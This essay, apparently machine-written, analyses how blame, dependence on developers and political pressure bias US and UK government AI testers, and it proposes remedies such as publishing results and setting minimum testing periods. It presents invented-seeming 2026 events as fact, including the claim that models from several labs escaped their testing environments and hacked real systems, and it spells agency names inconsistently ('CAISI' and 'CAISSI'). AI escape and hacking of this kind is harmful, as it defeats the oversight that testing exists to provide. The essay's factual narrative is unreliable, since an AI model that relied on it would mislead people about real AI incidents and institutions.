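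In October Trump also named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his AI "czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said the president had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

### Britain's place in the queue

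In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the developers were American companies. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI did not have the model.

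The American official described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, which seems to contradict this unless the Americans had gone first. AISI used to need only the developer's consent, and now it may also have to wait for Washington. Going first makes sense for security, because the country that tests a model early can start repairing the flaws it finds. But the rule also delays AISI, which has about eight times as much money as the American testers, so a danger that only AISI would have noticed stays hidden for longer.

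## Whether government AI testers lean toward caution, deference or neither

A government tester reports how dangerous an AI model is, and another official decides what to do about it. The tester can understate or overstate the danger, but she cannot make a false approval or a false refusal by herself, and the official shares the blame for any mistake. Sharing the blame does not necessarily make testers less likely than drug reviewers to lean one way or the other, because bias in the threshold formula depends on the ratio between an official's two blame weights, and sharing can change that ratio.

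The drug reviewer with weights of 0.9 for a false approval and 0.1 for a false refusal refuses anything with more than about a 3 per cent chance of being harmful. If she became an AI tester, she would lose the power to decide. She might still bear half as much blame as before if a model she passed caused a disaster, because investigators would read her report. If she raised a false alarm, the company would mostly blame the politician who held the model back, and her share of the blame might fall to a tenth of what it was. She would then be more cautious, warning about any model with more than about a 0.6 per cent chance of being harmful. But she would be lenient if nobody could trace a disaster to her report and the company knew who had written it, because she would have more to fear from giving a warning.

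### Why testers might be too cautious

If criminals used a model that the testers had passed to shut down a hospital's computers, an inquiry would ask who had examined the model and would find a dated report showing which tests nobody ran. Such a failure is easy to picture. Over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It is much harder to picture who loses from a needless delay, because a hospital will never know that a better model would have let somebody repair its software a month sooner.

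Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a well-known critic of this kind of caution. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments that plan around the worst outcomes prevent the best ones. He has since opposed licensing for AI on similar grounds. If he is right, treating testers more fairly would not help much, because their job is to look for bad outcomes. His argument has some merit. National-security tests produce evidence about what an attacker could do with a model but not about what everyone else could do with it, so even an accurate report could leave out much of what a politician needs to know.

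Frazier (2026) writes in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that David Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to postpone the testing order in May by warning that it might slow American innovation when the country was only narrowly ahead of China. Sacks also pointed out that the leading companies were already letting CAISI test their models. He apparently thought voluntary testing harmed innovation less than the order would.

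The little that is known about the testers' own verdicts does not suggest excessive caution. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". An official who mainly feared blame would have avoided a phrase that newspapers could quote against her after the first serious jailbreak, and would have written instead that her team had found no universal jailbreak in the time available. But this is a single verdict, and the public knows of it only through the company it favours.

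### Why they might defer to developers

A drug company must submit its data to the FDA before it can sell a drug. AI developers give CAISI and AISI access by choice, so if a tester embarrasses a company, her whole unit may lose access to its next model. CAISI's official task also depended on good relations. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes that task as collaborating with leading American developers to protect the private sector from security risks. A small unit can use the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised after the Fable dispute, but such help makes the testers depend on the company for more than access.

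Companies notice delay at once and know whom to call. Harm from a model that passed too easily may never be traced to that model. Several weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, so an attacker could have used any of them, or a combination. If outsiders hear about false alarms but cannot trace missed dangers, Leaver's account of complaint avoidance predicts that the less able testers will lean toward clearance.

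Testers' next jobs could also influence their decisions, since private AI companies pay far more than governments do and people already move in both directions. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Collin Burns, who was briefly chosen to run CAISI, had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American unit, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic.

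None of these careers is evidence of leniency. To find such evidence, researchers would have to compare how testers treated the companies they later joined with how they treated other companies, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did for patent examiners. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because there are so few testers and most of the reports are secret.

The patent office may also be a poor guide to AI testing. A law firm gains only when the examiner grants the patent, but a developer gains when a tester finds a flaw before criminals do. AI companies hire people to break their models, so showing a talent for it helps a tester get hired. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI repaired them within one business day and later publicised the work. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published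 about GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI had found.

A company welcomes a report of a flaw it can fix in a day, but is much less likely to welcome a finding that the whole model is too dangerous to sell. A tester who defers to developers could therefore still report flaws candidly. Her deference would show in her overall judgement of the model, and such judgements seldom become public.

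None of the three models' documents lists a vulnerability found by CAISI. That might mean its testers looked less hard, but they may also have reported what they found through classified channels, or the companies may have left it out. AISI also had almost six times as much money in 2026 and more than three times as many staff. (Transformer's comparison credits CAISI with $15 million for the year, because it counts half of a two-year government loan on top of the $10 million from Congress.)

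A shortage of staff can produce the same results as deference. An AI model, like a patent application, goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. Testers who run out of time will therefore tend to favour release, even if they don't care what the developer thinks, just as hurried patent examiners tend to grant patents.

CAISI needs nobody's permission to test a model that anyone can download, and NIST's website has its evaluation of one, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026. If CAISI's published reports on such models were consistently harsher than its confidential reports on similar models tested by agreement with their developers, that would suggest deference to developers. The comparison would have to use only American models, since officials might be harsher on a Chinese model for other reasons.

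### Why they might defer to political superiors

Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Axios reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. None of these actions required anyone to alter a finding, but everyone who now decides how to word a CAISI report knows about them.

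The unit's parent department also weakened a formal protection in August, when it cut language banning political interference from its scientific integrity policy, as Wang (2026) reports in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The change followed a report from the Census Bureau, another part of the department, that had ties to a Trump-aligned think tank, so it was apparently not aimed at AI testing.

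The plan to move senior CAISI officials into the White House has a parallel at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2025 the agency replaced an independent research office with a unit inside the office of its Administrator, a political appointee. An EPA official says the administration's priorities now sway the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). Choosing what to study interferes less with research than changing the findings, but testers are unlikely to report a danger that nobody asks them to look for.

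The officials in charge may also struggle to recognise good work. Frazier notes that Sean Cairncross, one of the two men the relocated officials would report to, told senators at his confirmation that he had no technical background in cybersecurity. He can hire people who have one, but without such help, a superior who cannot tell a thorough test from a superficial one has to judge the tester by something else, such as how much trouble her report causes.

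This kind of deference could push a verdict either way, because the superiors change their minds. In May the White House shelved a testing order as too burdensome, and in June it kept two companies' best models off the market. A tester who followed her superiors' wishes would have played down the danger in May and exaggerated it in June, though the models were equally dangerous in both months. She might also have been harder on Anthropic, which was in dispute with the government, than on its competitors.

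CAISI's own department had imposed the ban on Fable 5, so a favourable verdict from CAISI's researchers on 12 June would suggest independence. Anthropic's account gives no date for the verdict, which Anthropic made public on 30 June, the day the department lifted the controls, when praise for the safeguards suited everyone.

### Why they might lean neither way

AI researchers' reputations depend partly on being right. A researcher who calls a harmless model dangerous loses standing among her peers, as does one who misses a danger that somebody else finds. Other groups increasingly test the same models, so both mistakes can come to light within weeks, much sooner than the side effects of most drugs. Johnson reports, for instance, that Anthropic has given the outside evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Leaver's model predicts no lean toward either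 caution or deference when outsiders hear about both kinds of mistake. Good researchers can also find other work easily, so they have less reason to fear a superior.

All this holds only if other researchers can see the tester's conclusions. If only the developer and the White House read her report, only they can reward her for it. The argument is therefore much stronger for AISI, whose findings appear in the companies' documents, than for CAISSI, whose assessments have been secret since June. AISI has political ties too, because Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. This gives the institute influence but puts a politician close to its work.

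There is little evidence that the testers themselves are too cautious. AISI seems closer to neutral than CAISI. At CAISI, the strongest pressure now comes from political superiors, and dependence on developers and a lack of staff add to it. This judgement is based on the incentives, because nobody has published a finding in both its original and its softened form.

### Whose caution held the models back in June

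CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models days before they went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. Yet Transformer concludes that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" in the restrictions on those models and on GPT-5.6, and that its tests had little influence. It attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles.

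The government's own explanation supports this. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust. That complaint is about the company's behavior, so no test of a model could confirm or refute it.

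Technical evidence may have mattered more for GPT-5.6. CNN's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) quotes a source saying that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Testers are the obvious people to make that comparison, but the source did not say who did. The White House requested the limited release, and companies were confused about which part of the government was in charge of AI.

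So the caution in June came mainly from politicians, and unequal blame for errors explains some of it. Bessent, who would have had to answer for an attack on the banks, had pushed hardest for action in the spring. Once Anthropic's models were offline and customers had lost access, he and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help restore it. He may have been responding to each danger as it became visible, or he may have wanted orderly testing all along and seen the ban as a crude substitute.

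Companies have held back models too. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of a new model in September after tests revealed worrying autonomous behaviour. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its latest model and said the delay could last longer if the safeguards were not ready by January. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a model while it improved its monitoring. It presented these steps as its own decisions. GPT-5.6 remains the closest thing to a published case of government testing delaying a release, but the government imposed the restriction before most of the testing took place.

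### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Many proposals for AI regulation take the FDA as their model. Carpenter and colleagues identify two powers that make an approval regulator effective. It can compel a company to run experiments before selling a product, and it can keep the product off the market or remove it later. CAISI has neither power, so its staff won't necessarily behave like drug reviewers, even though both groups assess risky products.

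In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell consider giving a regulator both powers. The idea is attractive because, as with drugs, developers know more about their products than buyers do, the harm could be severe, and requiring experiments produces knowledge that nobody would otherwise have paid for. But they conclude that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI, for reasons that the events of 2026 illustrate.

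An AI product is harder to define than a drug. Every tablet of a drug is the same, and the company cannot change the formula without telling the FDA. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards, and Fable 5 returned in July with a classifier it had lacked in June. It is unclear whether an approval of the June version would have covered the July one.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial with a thousand patients gives a fair estimate of how often a common side effect will occur. But harmless conversations with an AI model, however many, don't show how likely a determined attacker is to find a technique that works, so officials may have no sound figure to compare with any approval threshold. The risks can also spread beyond users, since a drug mostly injures the people who take it, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never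 have used the model. Many parties also share responsibility for how a model behaves, including the developer, the cloud company that hosts it and the businesses that build products on it. After a disaster each can blame another, which weakens officials' fear that a false approval will be traced to them. The case for expecting overcaution depends on that fear.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation in the future. They suggest that governments could learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better testing methods, and that this might remove some of the obstacles.

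Mistakes about an AI model are easier to correct than mistakes about a drug if the developer can switch the model off. Anthropic switched off both its models on the day it received the directive, while the makers of Makena kept an ineffective drug on sale for years after the FDA's drug centre had proposed withdrawing it. Early release is therefore less risky for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, provided somebody is watching for trouble and willing to act. This does not apply to a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot switch off their copies.

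### Who would have to prove what

When tests are inconclusive, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that after 30 days the testers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would seriously help attackers, but cannot prove it either way. With the same report from the testers, the model stays off the market if the developer has to prove it is safe, but goes on sale if the government has to prove it is dangerous. For new and poorly understood abilities, the burden of proof could therefore matter more than any bias among the testers.

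Drug companies bear that burden in the United States. There has been no settled rule for AI. The June order left developers free to go ahead whatever the tests found, but Anthropic still had to persuade officials to lift the export controls. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that favours AI safety rules, told CNN that the government was right to want the power to recall dangerous models, but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

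Two bills that Congress considered in 2026 would have left this question largely open, judging by Transformer's account in July. The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require frontier developers to have a government-licensed auditor. CAISI, moved out of NIST but still within the Commerce Department, would license and oversee the auditors. A developer would have to submit to an examination, but it could release its model without proving anything or following its auditor's recommendations.

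CAISI's staff could then be blamed for the quality of the auditors as well as for their own tests, and a disaster might expose a bad licence they had granted years before. If developers could choose among licensed auditors, the auditors would also have a reason to please them. According to Transformer, the bill had little chance in that Congress because most Democrats considered its limits on state AI laws too broad.

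The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing work into law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million, and order a study of whether the unit needs more authority or a different home. It would not require models to pass a test, so neither side would have to prove its case before a release. Its drafters wanted funding closer to the $100 million in the Obernolte and Trahan draft, but a House rule capped the amount.

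The proposed study addresses a real incentive problem, because the unit sits in the Commerce Department, which exists mainly to promote economic growth. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole's theory suggests that officials would work harder with a single clear mission, but it is less helpful for identifying which department would provide one. A unit in a military department might well judge models by their usefulness to the military.

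Johnson reports that Amodei has proposed going further, with a law allowing CAISSI to determine when companies should pause the training or release of new models. CAISSI would become a gatekeeper, or nearly one, and the old complaint about the FDA would apply to it. Unless the law said what evidence was enough for a pause, each decision would fall to officials who could lose their jobs for making it. The House that takes office in January 2027 will have a Democratic majority whose leader has promised to make AI regulation a priority, so Congress may soon have to decide what evidence is enough.

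### Remedies and the evidence for them

Publishing test results would do the most to reward accuracy, because outsiders could then see both missed dangers and false alarms. Leaver recommended public audits of utility regulators for that reason. In car safety, government researchers already crash cars into walls and share the results with the public, as ABC News points out. Publication would also give users better information, which Carpenter and colleagues count among the benefits of approval regulation.

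Testers might have to withhold the description of a flaw until the company had fixed it, because some details would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding everything. Yet the White House cyber office withheld all 30 of its records on the voluntary review framework, citing national security among its reasons (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*). Publication also risks making officials concentrate on whatever the public can see. Chinese officials, for example, cleaned up the rivers just upstream of monitoring stations and neglected the water below them. Similarly, a testing unit that published only its discoveries would have a reason to produce alarming ones.

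Reporting the losses from delay would correct a different bias, the tendency to overlook people who are waiting. CAISI could record how long it had each model, what it learned in that time, and who went without the model meanwhile. FDA approvals bunched in the month of each deadline, which suggests that officials respond strongly once delay becomes visible. But some studies found more safety problems among the drugs approved in a hurry, which suggests that delay should be reported but not penalized. Developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their losses, so someone else should estimate them.

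Thresholds fixed in advance would protect testers from bargaining. If the law stated which results count as a failure, neither a company nor a minister could talk a tester out of reporting one, and nobody could blame her for applying the rule. Congress took this approach with failing banks in 1991. But one fixed number can suit some products badly, as the FDA's usual significance level seems to do with drugs for dying patients. AI abilities also change far faster than drugs do, so somebody would have to revise the thresholds often, and each revision would reopen the bargaining.

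A law could set a minimum time for testing even if nobody can agree on which results should stop a release. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a minimum wait before a company may use a new model internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start when the company filed a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. It might last ten days at first and rise to 90 as dangers become harder to detect, with an exception for emergencies. The FDA's deadlines set a maximum and so encourage haste, whereas a minimum would discourage it, and no company could blame an individual tester for the wait. Nobody yet knows how well this would work, but Anthropic plans to experiment with a two-week delay before it uses frontier models to train later ones.

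Separate teams for clearance and later monitoring would spare monitors the embarrassment of reversing their own verdicts. The evidence for this remedy is mostly testimony from FDA staff who said that reviewers protected the drugs they had approved. AI testers face a similar problem, because every new jailbreak casts doubt on the people who praised the safeguards. CAISI may be too small to divide in two. AISI could do some of the monitoring if it had access to the newest models. Private evaluators could also do some, though they depend on the developers even more than government testers do. The monitors would also need to answer for false alarms, or they too would be overly cautious.

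Secure terms would mainly reduce deference to political superiors. In Leaver's data, utility commissions whose members served longer terms were more willing to review a company's prices. The comparison is loose, because those commissioners worried about finding their next job, while CAISSI's directors have had to worry about keeping their current one. The AI Security and Innovation Act would make it harder to abolish the unit or take away its work, but a president could still remove a director after four days unless Congress limited the grounds for dismissal. Even with a fixed term, the testers would need to stay on good terms with developers unless they had a legal right of access.

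Limits on later jobs are the hardest remedy to design. Taking officials off a company's files once they apply to work there would achieve little, because only five developers had signed testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026, and almost any tester who hopes for a job at a leading company is already testing a possible employer. A long ban on joining developers would prevent more favours, but it would drive away the people best able to find flaws, whose potential earnings elsewhere governments already struggle to match. A less disruptive safeguard would be to have a second team repeat a random sample of each tester's work. If a tester later joined a developer, investigators could check whether she had found fewer problems in its models than her colleagues did.
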